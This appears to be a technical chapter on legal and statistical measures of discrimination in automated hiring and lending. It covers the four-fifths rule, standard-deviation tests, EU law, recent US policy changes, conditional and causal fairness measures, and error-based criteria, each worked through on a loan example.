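In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which population to compare jurors against. A judge appointed a few commissioners, who picked prospective jurors from the community. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the county's population but only 39% of the people summoned. The majority accepted that comparison. Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that the comparison should use the people eligible to serve, not the whole population.

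In employment cases the Court has since insisted on a narrower comparison. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. A lower court had found a prima facie case in that contrast alone. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that employers who could be sued over such figures would have little practical choice but to adopt racial quotas. It required a comparison with people qualified for the jobs in dispute and evidence that a specific hiring practice had caused the gap.

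Even applicants can be the wrong population for comparing selection rates. If an employer recruits heavily in one community and attracts many weak applications, that group's selection rate falls although the hiring rule is the same. If an employer has a reputation for turning women away, only the strongest women may apply, and men's and women's selection rates may look equal. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule allow for both situations.

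### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8, meaning a selection rate less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978).

The lender's impact ratio is 0.60, so it fails the four-fifths rule. To pass with the comparison group's rate unchanged, it would have to approve 40% of protected applicants, or 160 people instead of 120. This is only an illustration, because the guidelines cover employment, not credit. The largest gap the rule allows is one-fifth of the highest selection rate, so it is 2 percentage points when that rate is 10%, 10 points when it is 50%, and 18 points when it is 90%.

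The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In that case, the agencies can look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact when the group is underrepresented in its workforce.

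Under the guidelines, agencies also look first at the whole selection process. If a résumé-screening program has an impact ratio of 0.6 but later interviews bring the final ratio above 0.8, the agencies will not usually examine the program separately. This enforcement policy does not give employers a defence in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the process.

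### Two or three standard deviations

*Castaneda* supplied a different test. Over 11 years, Hidalgo County summoned 870 people for grand jury service. Random selection from a population that was 79.1% Mexican American would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but the county summoned 339. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from the expected number, is

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

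so the shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court wrote that with large samples, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

For the lender, the same formula gives a standard deviation of √(420 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 10, so the shortfall of 48 loans is 4.8 standard deviations. The earlier calculation put the gap at 6.5 standard errors, so the lender fails the test either way. The results differ mainly because the jury formula assumes a pool much larger than the number of people picked, as it was in the county, whereas the lender approves 42% of its applicants.

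In a small sample, a large shortfall can amount to only a few standard deviations. In *Hanson Joseph Boykins v. Ross Maggio, Jr.* (1983), a federal appeals court considered juries in Louisiana, using a black population share of 13.9%. Of 670 people called, 79 were black and the court expected 93, a shortfall of 1.56 standard deviations. Of the 192 who became jurors, 17 were black and the court expected 27. That shortfall was more than a third of the expected number, but only two standard deviations, the bottom of the range in *Castaneda*. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, found that a single year's figures were too few to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, and considered seven years instead.

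The number of standard deviations depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so it can contradict the four-fifths rule:

| Applicants | Selection rates (comparison, protected) | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors | Two-or-three test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50%, 30% | 0.60 | Fails | 1.5 | Passes |
| 1,000 | 50%, 30% | 0.60 | Fails | 6.5 | Fails |
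| 1,000 | 50%, 40% | 0.80 | Passes | 3.1 | Fails |
| 1,000,000 | 50%, 49.5% | 0.99 | Passes | 4.9 | Fails |

The third row matters most to an engineer because a classifier trained to satisfy the four-fifths rule exactly would still produce a statistically significant gap, and a plaintiff could sue the lender over it.

### The European approach

EU law has no equivalent of the 0.8 threshold. Under its equality directives, a rule that puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. Statistics can help establish those facts, but the directives do not specify how large a gap must be.

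The Court of Justice came closest to setting a numerical threshold in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). Britain allowed employees to claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The Court, applying an older form of the test, thought these figures did not on their face show a "considerably smaller" percentage of women. It added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted and stayed relatively constant over a long period. The measures in the previous section do not account for persistence, since each describes a single set of decisions.

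The Court also compared the shares of men and women who could not meet the condition. The impact ratio was 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but women were 1.38 times as likely as men to fail to meet the condition. So European judges can consider both ratios without committing to either.

### Did British law set a limit of 0.05?

Machine-learning papers often say that a risk-difference limit of five percentage points comes from law. In *Fairness-aware Classification*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) state that the 1975 British legislation on sex discrimination "sets τ = 0.05". They cite no source for this, but use the figure to judge whether classifiers in an invented university admissions example are fair.

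Under section 1 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, a requirement that an employer applies equally to both sexes is discriminatory if a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than of men can meet it, the employer cannot justify it, and it works to the detriment of a woman who cannot meet it. The definition contains no number and doesn't specify whether to subtract one proportion from the other or divide them. This may be why the surveys by Žliobaitė and by Romei and Ruggieri differ on whether the Act states a ratio or a difference.

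British courts did not apply a limit of five percentage points (0.05) either, and it would have given the opposite answer in two cases. In *London Underground v. Edwards (No 2)* (1998), a single mother challenged a new shift roster for train operators. All 2,023 men could work it, as could 20 of the 21 women, a gap of 4.8 points. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a considerably smaller proportion of women than men could work it. In *Seymour-Smith*, a gap of 8.5 points was not enough on its face.

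The number's origin in the literature is unclear. It was not standard in the early work on discrimination discovery, where Ruggieri and colleagues let the analyst set the threshold between lawful and unlawful discrimination and expressed it as a ratio. Parliament has since replaced the Act with the Equality Act 2010, which uses the European phrase "particular disadvantage".

A five-point tolerance may still be sensible, but an engineer has to justify it on other grounds. It is stricter than the four-fifths rule when the higher selection rate is above 25%, and looser when that rate is below 25%.

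Zhang and colleagues have stronger legal support for limiting the gap in both directions and for criticising an earlier method for ignoring "reverse bias". The 1975 Act protected men on the same terms as women, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact law protects majority and minority groups equally.

### Executive Order 14281 and what followed

The US federal government has been withdrawing from this area of law since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order's stated goal was to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions based on the theory.

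Agencies then changed their regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists similar rescissions at the departments of Transportation and the Interior, and a proposed one at Housing and Urban Development. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change to credit enforcement is part of the same campaign.

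On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on employment that keeps the three steps of a Title VII case but makes each much harder for workers. They must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the gap. The employer only has to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores do. Any alternative must work just as well and cost no more. On this reading, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 would face little legal risk unless its selection method had no plausible connection to the job. The office also calls the Uniform Guidelines unlawful, partly because they require between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation from employers that want to validate a test.

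The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court confined a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. But *Callais* was about electoral districts, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact test for employment into Title VII itself in 1991. The opinion does not bind courts, and it acknowledges that the Supreme Court left open in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) whether that test is constitutional.

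Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, so the legal test should still be whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The disagreement is largely about the second step. If any rational connection to the job is enough, an employer could defend a model by pointing to a correlation, but an employer who has to validate the model must show that the correlation is strong enough to matter.

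Agencies have acted on the opinion, but the statute is unchanged. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree reported in July that the agency projected in its agenda a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

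Ogletree stresses that workers and state agencies could still sue after a rescission. Employers would lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related, though courts might continue to find the old standards persuasive. An employer that stopped measuring its impact ratios could therefore face the same liability with less evidence for its defence.

### Audit rules for automated tools

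Some states and cities are moving the other way. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to get an independent audit before using certain automated tools to screen candidates. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected category. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The employer must publish the resulting impact ratios.

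The audit law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might be able to use that figure in a lawsuit under other laws. New York City's Human Rights Law allows disparate-impact claims, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability*, which also mentions new laws on unlawful bias in Colorado and Illinois.

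The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not require a particular fairness metric or threshold. For high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias. They therefore have to choose their own measure, and may have to justify it under equality law that sets no numerical threshold either.

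### Is it discrimination to use group labels?

An engineer needs group labels to enforce a fairness constraint, and using them may itself be direct discrimination. The clearest case is setting separate cut-off scores for each group. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out this form of post-processing, at least for a hiring test.

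A constraint applied only during training is harder to classify, because the finished model treats two applicants with identical details the same way. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably still object, because it argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and a constraint on risk difference is meant to alter the balance between groups. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made the city liable. An engineer who discards an accurate model because of its selection rates is arguably doing what New Haven did.

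Defenders of constraints can also cite *Ricci*, where the Court said that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity. The firefighters in that case had already taken the exam and were relying on the results, whereas nobody has a claim to a score from a model still in training.

The third step of a Title VII case also presupposes that employers pay attention to group outcomes. An employer can lose by refusing to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact, and it cannot identify such a practice without comparing selection rates by group. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with less impact when two are about equally valid. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects much of the guidelines but keeps the third step, so its theory must allow some comparisons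 of this kind.

Explicit preferences have lost official support. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action at the end of June 2026, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The rescission did not overturn the 1979 and 1987 Supreme Court rulings that permit some voluntary affirmative action plans, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026), but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions have undermined those rulings.

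The strongest defence of a training constraint is that it produced an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, which is the kind of alternative sought at the third step. The defence weakens if the engineer gives up accuracy to reach a fixed number, because the constraint then looks more like the quotas that the Supreme Court warned against in *Wards Cove*. A record of the accuracy and selection rates of each model considered would give an employer evidence of whether it had made that trade.

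## Measures that compare like with like

Two groups may have different selection rates because they differ in something that the decision-maker may properly consider. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, a gap of 9 percentage points. But *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) recounts that a comparison within departments showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard for anyone to enter.

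The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* lists the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications:

| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
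| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of where people applied, a companion page from the University of Pennsylvania averages each sex's six admission rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women.

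Nearly all of the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, the averages for men and women are both 33%. The data from the six departments are therefore better evidence that Berkeley did not favour men than that it favoured women.

### The unexplained difference

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders turned the Berkeley argument into a measure, the unexplained difference. It is the risk difference minus the part that a chosen explanatory variable accounts for. Suppose the lender in the running example also records whether each applicant's income is high or low:

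| | Comparison group | Approved | Protected group | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 400 | 260 (65%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Low income | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| All | 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |

The explained part is

explained = Σ [P(zᵢ | S = 0) − P(zᵢ | S = 1)] × p*(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is one value of the explanatory variable, here an income band, and p*(zᵢ) is the approval rate that everyone in the band should have had. The usual choice for p* is the plain average of the two groups' rates, which is 62.5% for high incomes and 20% for low ones. Two-thirds of the comparison group has a high income, against a quarter of the protected group, a difference of 0.417. The difference for low incomes is the same with the opposite sign, so

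explained = 0.417 × 0.625 − 0.417 × 0.20 ≈ 0.177

unexplained = 0.200 − 0.177 ≈ 0.023

Income accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap. The rest comes entirely from high-income applicants, of whom the lender approved 65% in one group and 60% in the other. The standard error of that 5-point difference is 5.4 points, so chance could easily explain it, though not the raw gap of 20 points. Dividing applicants into bands (strata) makes any measure less precise because each comparison uses fewer people.

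The plain average gives 100 protected applicants as much weight as 400 others. Žliobaitė and colleagues justify this with an invented university. Medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science admits 35% and 45%. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine, and of 1,000 men, 800 apply to computer science. Overall, the university admits 19% of women and 41% of men. With plain averages, choice of programme explains 12 points of the 22-point gap, and the remaining 10 equal the bias within each programme.

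Using each programme's actual admission rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would have attributed 15.6 points to the choice of programme and left only 6.4 unexplained. But the actual rate for medicine is low partly because the university is biased against women and most applicants to medicine are women, so using it would count some of that bias as an effect of medicine's high standards. The plain average of the men's and women's rates assumes that the bias helps men about as much as it hurts women. A user who thinks the university only marked women down should take the men's rates as correct.

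A raw gap of zero does not rule out gaps within programmes. Suppose that, at the same university, only 25% of women and 75% of men applied to medicine. The university would then admit 30% of each sex and satisfy a constraint on risk difference, although women's admission rate would still be 10 percentage points lower than men's in both programmes.

Such a constraint can also be too strict. If the lender treats people with equal incomes equally, its risk difference is 0.417 times the difference between the approval rates for high and low incomes. This is zero only if the lender approves both income bands at the same rate, in effect ignoring income. To close the gap while still preferring high incomes, the lender must treat people with the same income differently according to their group. For instance, if it approved 42% of each group overall and 62.5% of high-income applicants in each, it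 would approve 35% of low-income protected applicants and 1% of other low-income applicants.

Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, and they adapted Kamiran and Calders's massaging to avoid it. Local massaging relabels past decisions separately within each income band until both groups reach p*. In the loan example, about 10 high-income approvals in the comparison group become denials, and two or three high-income denials in the protected group become approvals. Ordinary massaging needed 48 swaps, or 96 changed labels. The local version leaves a 17.7-point gap in the training data, all of it explained by income.

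### Who decides what counts as an explanation

The lender's unexplained difference is 2.3 points if income is a legitimate explanation and 20 points if it isn't. The formula can be applied to any variable. When Žliobaitė and colleagues tried each column of the Census income data, race explained none of the gap between men and women, while the column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife explained a large part of it. They considered that column a poor justification because it practically reveals the person's sex, and thought working hours a more reasonable one. But they leave the decision about which explanations are legitimate to the law or to experts in the field. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013) does the same, and gives education as an example of an acceptable explanation.

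More recent work has not found a mathematical solution to this. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) discusses conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates within each stratum, and argues that somebody still has to justify the choice of strata on other grounds. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that the variables can carry historical unfairness.

If employers have kept members of the protected group out of well-paid jobs, a lender that relies on income passes on the effects of that discrimination without adding any of its own. Suppose that with fair hiring, half of the protected group would have had high incomes instead of a quarter. An analyst who accepts only the income difference that would have remained, 66.7% against 50%, finds that income explains about 7 of the 20 points and leaves 13. Both the 2.3 and the 13 are correctly calculated, and the choice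 between them depends on whether a lender should answer for what employers did.

The decision-maker may also discriminate through the variable itself. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. An analyst who compared black and white applicants with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap in hiring, because the comparison removes the effect of the rule the workers were challenging. Controlling for neighbourhood would hide redlining for the same reason. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that past decision-makers discriminated only directly, not through a proxy.

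Leaving variables out is risky too. If loan officers consider payment history, and it correlates with race but is missing from the data, an analyst may find discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race and sex, to estimate the risk of each case, such as an applicant's chance of default.
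2. Compare decisions between groups among people with the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how far an important factor missing from the data could change the result.

A diploma requirement then justifies a gap only to the extent that diplomas predict good work. Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The disparities were substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded variable.

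This method handles irrelevant requirements well but not inherited disadvantage. If employer discrimination has made some applicants more likely to default, their estimated risk is higher and the method allows their denials. Lenders also have repayment records only for people they approved, so their risk estimates for everyone else are partly guesswork. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would also object to the premise. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, they argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, meaning equality in practice, and recommend metrics that do not treat existing inequalities as a neutral starting point.

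A sensible precaution is to publish both the raw gap and the gap within each stratum, and to say who chose the strata and why. Readers who reject income as an explanation for the gap can then use the raw figure.

### Conditional demographic disparity and propensity strata

Demographic disparity is the protected group's share of denials minus its share of approvals. The lender denied 580 people, of whom 280 (48.3%) belong to the protected group, and approved 420, of whom 120 (28.6%) do, so the disparity is 0.197.

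AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* defines conditional demographic disparity as the average of this figure over the strata, weighted by the number of people in each. Among high-income applicants, the protected group makes up 22.2% of denials and 18.8% of approvals, a disparity of 0.035. Among low-income applicants, it makes up 60% of both, a disparity of 0. Each income band contains half of the applicants, so the conditional disparity is 0.017.

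For the Berkeley admissions data, AWS calculates a disparity of 0.14 because women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones. Averaging the disparities within the six departments in the table, weighted by department size, gives about −0.02. AWS recommends this weighted measure for exploring objective justification, the defence available in European indirect-discrimination cases.

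In the loan example, the demographic disparity is almost the same as the risk difference, but only because the lender approves close to half of its applicants. If the lender approved 2% of the comparison group and 1% of the protected group, the risk difference would be 0.01 and the demographic disparity would be 0.15. An engineer therefore cannot use the same tolerance for both measures.

Averaging can also hide opposite gaps. A bank that favours men for car loans and women for home loans could have a conditional disparity of zero. An engineer can avoid this by limiting the gap in each stratum, but small strata will often exceed the limit by chance. Auditors face the same choice when they use other measures within strata, such as the impact ratios that *Applied and Filtered* (2026) uses in an audit of a public employment agency.

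Two income bands are easy to handle, but twenty characteristics with three values each would produce about 3.5 billion combinations, nearly all of them empty. Propensity scores reduce the characteristics to a single number, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics belongs to the protected group. In the method Žliobaitė describes, the analyst estimates the scores with logistic regression, divides them into five ranges, and compares the groups' selection rates within each range. If income is the only characteristic, high-income applicants have a score of 0.20 (100 of 500) and low-income applicants 0.60 (300 of 500), so grouping by score gives the same two income bands.

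The drawback is that the method treats every characteristic in the regression, including proxies for group membership, as an acceptable explanation for a difference in outcomes. The better the characteristics predict a person's group, the fewer comparisons are possible. In a fully segregated town, a regression that includes the address would give everyone a score near 0 or 1, and no stratum would contain both groups.

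The belift ratio, another measure in Žliobaitė's survey, is at the opposite extreme. It rules out any variable that correlates with the protected trait as an explanation for a difference. That standard would have prohibited Berkeley's departments from having different admission rates, because men and women applied to them in different proportions.

### Situation testing and consistency

Situation testing looks for the individual people who lost out, whereas strata reveal only gaps between groups. For each denied applicant from the protected group, the program finds the k most similar members of that group and the k most similar members of the comparison group. It subtracts the approval rate among the protected neighbours from the rate among the comparison neighbours, and flags the applicant if the difference reaches a threshold t. The measure is the share of denied protected applicants whom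 the program flags.

If income is the only characteristic and the neighbours are typical of their income band, the difference is 5 points for high-income applicants and 0 for low-income ones. The program flags nobody when t is 10 points, but when t is 5 points it flags all 40 denied high-income applicants, or 14% of the 280 denials. The result is very sensitive to t, so an analyst should report it for several values of t.

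Consistency is a related measure that ignores group membership when it looks for neighbours:

C = 1 − (1/kN) Σᵢ Σⱼ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|

Here N is the number of people, and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i. C is 1 if everyone gets the same decision as all of their neighbours. Žliobaitė shows that C can miss the worst possible discrimination, even though it sounds like a natural definition of treating like cases alike.

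Suppose the lender looks only at where applicants live. All 400 protected applicants live in one neighbourhood and all 600 others in another, and the lender denies everyone in the first and approves everyone in the second. The risk difference is 1, its maximum. Consistency is also 1, a perfect score, because each applicant's nearest neighbours live in the same part of town and got the same decision. It stays at 1 as long as k, the number of neighbours compared, is at most 399, and falls only to 0.87 when k is 599.

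Situation testing would flag all 400 protected applicants, because it has to take its comparison applicants from the other neighbourhood, where everyone got a loan. The lender could reply that those applicants are not similar to the protected ones. If the analyst accepts only close matches, there is nobody to compare the protected applicants with.

Even close matches may be the wrong people to compare. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) distinguishes a comparator who differs from the complainant only in the protected trait ("all else equal") from one whose other characteristics also change to reflect the effects of that trait ("with the appropriate adjustments being made"). US courts have used the first kind of comparator. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another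 race and everything else had been the same (cited in Shingaki and Kuroki, *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, 2024).

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) use the adjusted comparator in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who have about the same salary and balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use a causal model of how sex affects salary and savings to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare the approval rate of women with finances like her actual ones with that of men with finances like the estimated ones.

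Their method finds more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, but it counts the effect of lower salaries as discrimination and the ordinary method does not. The higher count therefore does not show that their method is more accurate. It is most useful where the salary gap is itself unjust and the bank is the right party to correct it.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also improve on counterfactual fairness, a popular criterion requiring that a person and that person's counterfactual version get the same decision. They compare groups of similar people rather than a single pair, which lets them attach a confidence interval to the result. They found that people near the cut-off can face discrimination even when a model passes the single-pair test.

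### Splitting the gap by cause

Causal measures divide the risk difference according to how it arises. The indirect part is the effect that group membership has on the decision through a chosen intermediate variable (a mediator), such as income. The direct part is the effect that does not pass through the mediator. The spurious part comes from common causes. If the protected trait is religion, for example, the place where someone grew up may affect both religion and income.

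Shingaki and Kuroki take this split from earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) and by Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. Let Ŷ(s, M(s′)) be the decision that a person would get as a member of group s with the income that the person would have had as a member of group s′. As before, group 1 is the protected group. Then

direct = P(Ŷ(0, M(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1)

indirect = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, M(1)) = 1)

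spurious = risk difference − direct − indirect

Suppose group membership affects income and there are no common causes. If protected applicants had the comparison group's incomes but kept their own approval rates within each income band, the lender would approve 0.60 × 2/3 + 0.20 × 1/3 = 46.7% of them. The direct part is 50 − 46.7 = 3.3 points, and the indirect part is 46.7 − 30 = 16.7 points.

*The Fairness Field Guide* defines the direct effect with the mediator at its reference level, which here means using the protected group's incomes instead of the comparison group's. This gives a direct effect of 1.25 points. Under these assumptions, the unexplained difference of 2.3 points is the average of this effect and the one calculated with the comparison group's incomes.

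The assumptions matter more than the choice of formula. The estimates are valid only if no unrecorded factor affects any two of group, income and decision, and if the data contain people from both groups in every income band. An analyst can check the income bands but usually cannot rule out unrecorded factors. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that the causal model has no ground truth, and present theirs as an agreed view of the problem that may not be the only or the correct one.

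Different causal models can give different results from identical data. Suppose that being in the protected group does not lower anyone's income, and that incomes differ between the groups only because a common cause, such as place of upbringing, affects both income and group membership. If the common cause affects the lender's decision only through income, the same table gives a direct part of 2.5 points, an indirect part of 0 and a spurious part of 17.5. This is why *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) argues that measures based only on observed data cannot settle questions of fairness. The causal model needed to settle them has to come from outside the data, and the parties to a dispute may not agree on one.

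A risk difference of zero does not guarantee that the three parts are zero, because they can cancel out, as they did at the university that admitted 30% of each sex. The indirect part can also mix fair and unfair influences. For example, group membership might affect a loan decision through both income, which an analyst accepts, and neighbourhood, which the analyst does not. *The Fairness Field Guide* recommends path-specific effects for such cases. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables affect which, marks the unacceptable routes from group to decision, and estimates the effect along those routes alone.

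An engineer can use a path-specific effect as a fairness constraint by requiring it to stay within the tolerance τ in either direction. In the loan example, if the route through income is acceptable and every other route is not, the constraint is

| (2/3)(h₀ − h₁) + (1/3)(l₀ − l₁) | ≤ τ

where h and l are the approval rates for high and low incomes in each group, and the fractions are the comparison group's income shares. Those shares do not depend on the classifier, so the algorithm only has to control four approval rates. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, apply the idea one stage earlier and remove the unacceptable effects from the historical data before training.

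With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender already meets this constraint, because its direct effect is 3.3 points. If the engineer also marks the route through income as unacceptable, the constraint applies to the whole 20-point gap. The lender would then have to approve 60 more protected applicants, assuming the comparison group's approval rate stays the same.

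## Measures based on errors and on the meaning of a score

Lenders care about income mainly because it helps them predict who will repay. An analyst who knew who would repay could compare like with like directly. Suppose, then, that the analyst knows the true outcome Y for all 1,000 applicants in the running example, including those the lender turned down:

| | Protected group | Comparison group |
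|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 96 | 252 |
| Would repay, denied | 64 | 108 |
| Would default, approved | 24 | 48 |
| Would default, denied | 216 | 192 |
| All applicants | 400 | 600 |

The base rate, or share of a group that would repay, is 40% in the protected group (160 of 400) and 60% in the comparison group (360 of 600). A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve those shares, so its risk difference would be 20 percentage points, the same as this lender's. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to demographic parity, the requirement of equal selection rates, because it rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ. Demographic parity also allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

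### Four comparisons of the same decisions

Hardt and colleagues propose two requirements that use the true outcome. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default (Y = 0). Predictive parity conditions on the decision instead of the outcome, and requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. Equal accuracy requires that the lender's decisions be correct equally often for each group.

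| Requirement | Rate to compare | Protected | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Approval among repayers (true positive rate, TPR) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds | TPR, and approval among defaulters (false positive rate, FPR) | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Predictive parity | Repayment among the approved (positive predictive value, PPV) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
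| Equal accuracy | Share of correct decisions | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 |

To reduce equalized odds to one number, Fairlearn takes the larger of the two gaps, which here are both 0.10.

By the first two measures, the lender is unfair to the protected group. Its creditworthy members have a 60% chance of a loan, compared with 70% for other creditworthy applicants, and its members who would default are also less likely to get one. By the last two, the lender favors the protected group. Approved protected applicants default more often than other approved applicants (20% against 16%), as would happen if the lender had set a lower bar for them. Among denied applicants, 36% of the comparison group would have repaid, against 23% of the protected group, which is also consistent with a lower bar. The lender is also wrong about the comparison group more often, but this is weak evidence about fairness because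 accuracy counts a correct denial as a success, and correct denials make up 54% of all decisions about the protected group and 32% of those about the comparison group.

The evidence is stronger for one of the two complaints than for the other. The gaps in approval among repayers and defaulters are 2.2 and 3.1 standard errors from zero. The gaps in predictive parity and accuracy are only 0.9 and 1.5 standard errors from zero, so chance could explain them.

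Which error matters most depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates (the share of true cases that go undetected) for a screening test that leads to a second look. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity in lending partly because it gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. If a lender predicts badly for a small group, creditworthy members of that group normally lose out. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve more of them, along with more bad risks, until it finds better data.

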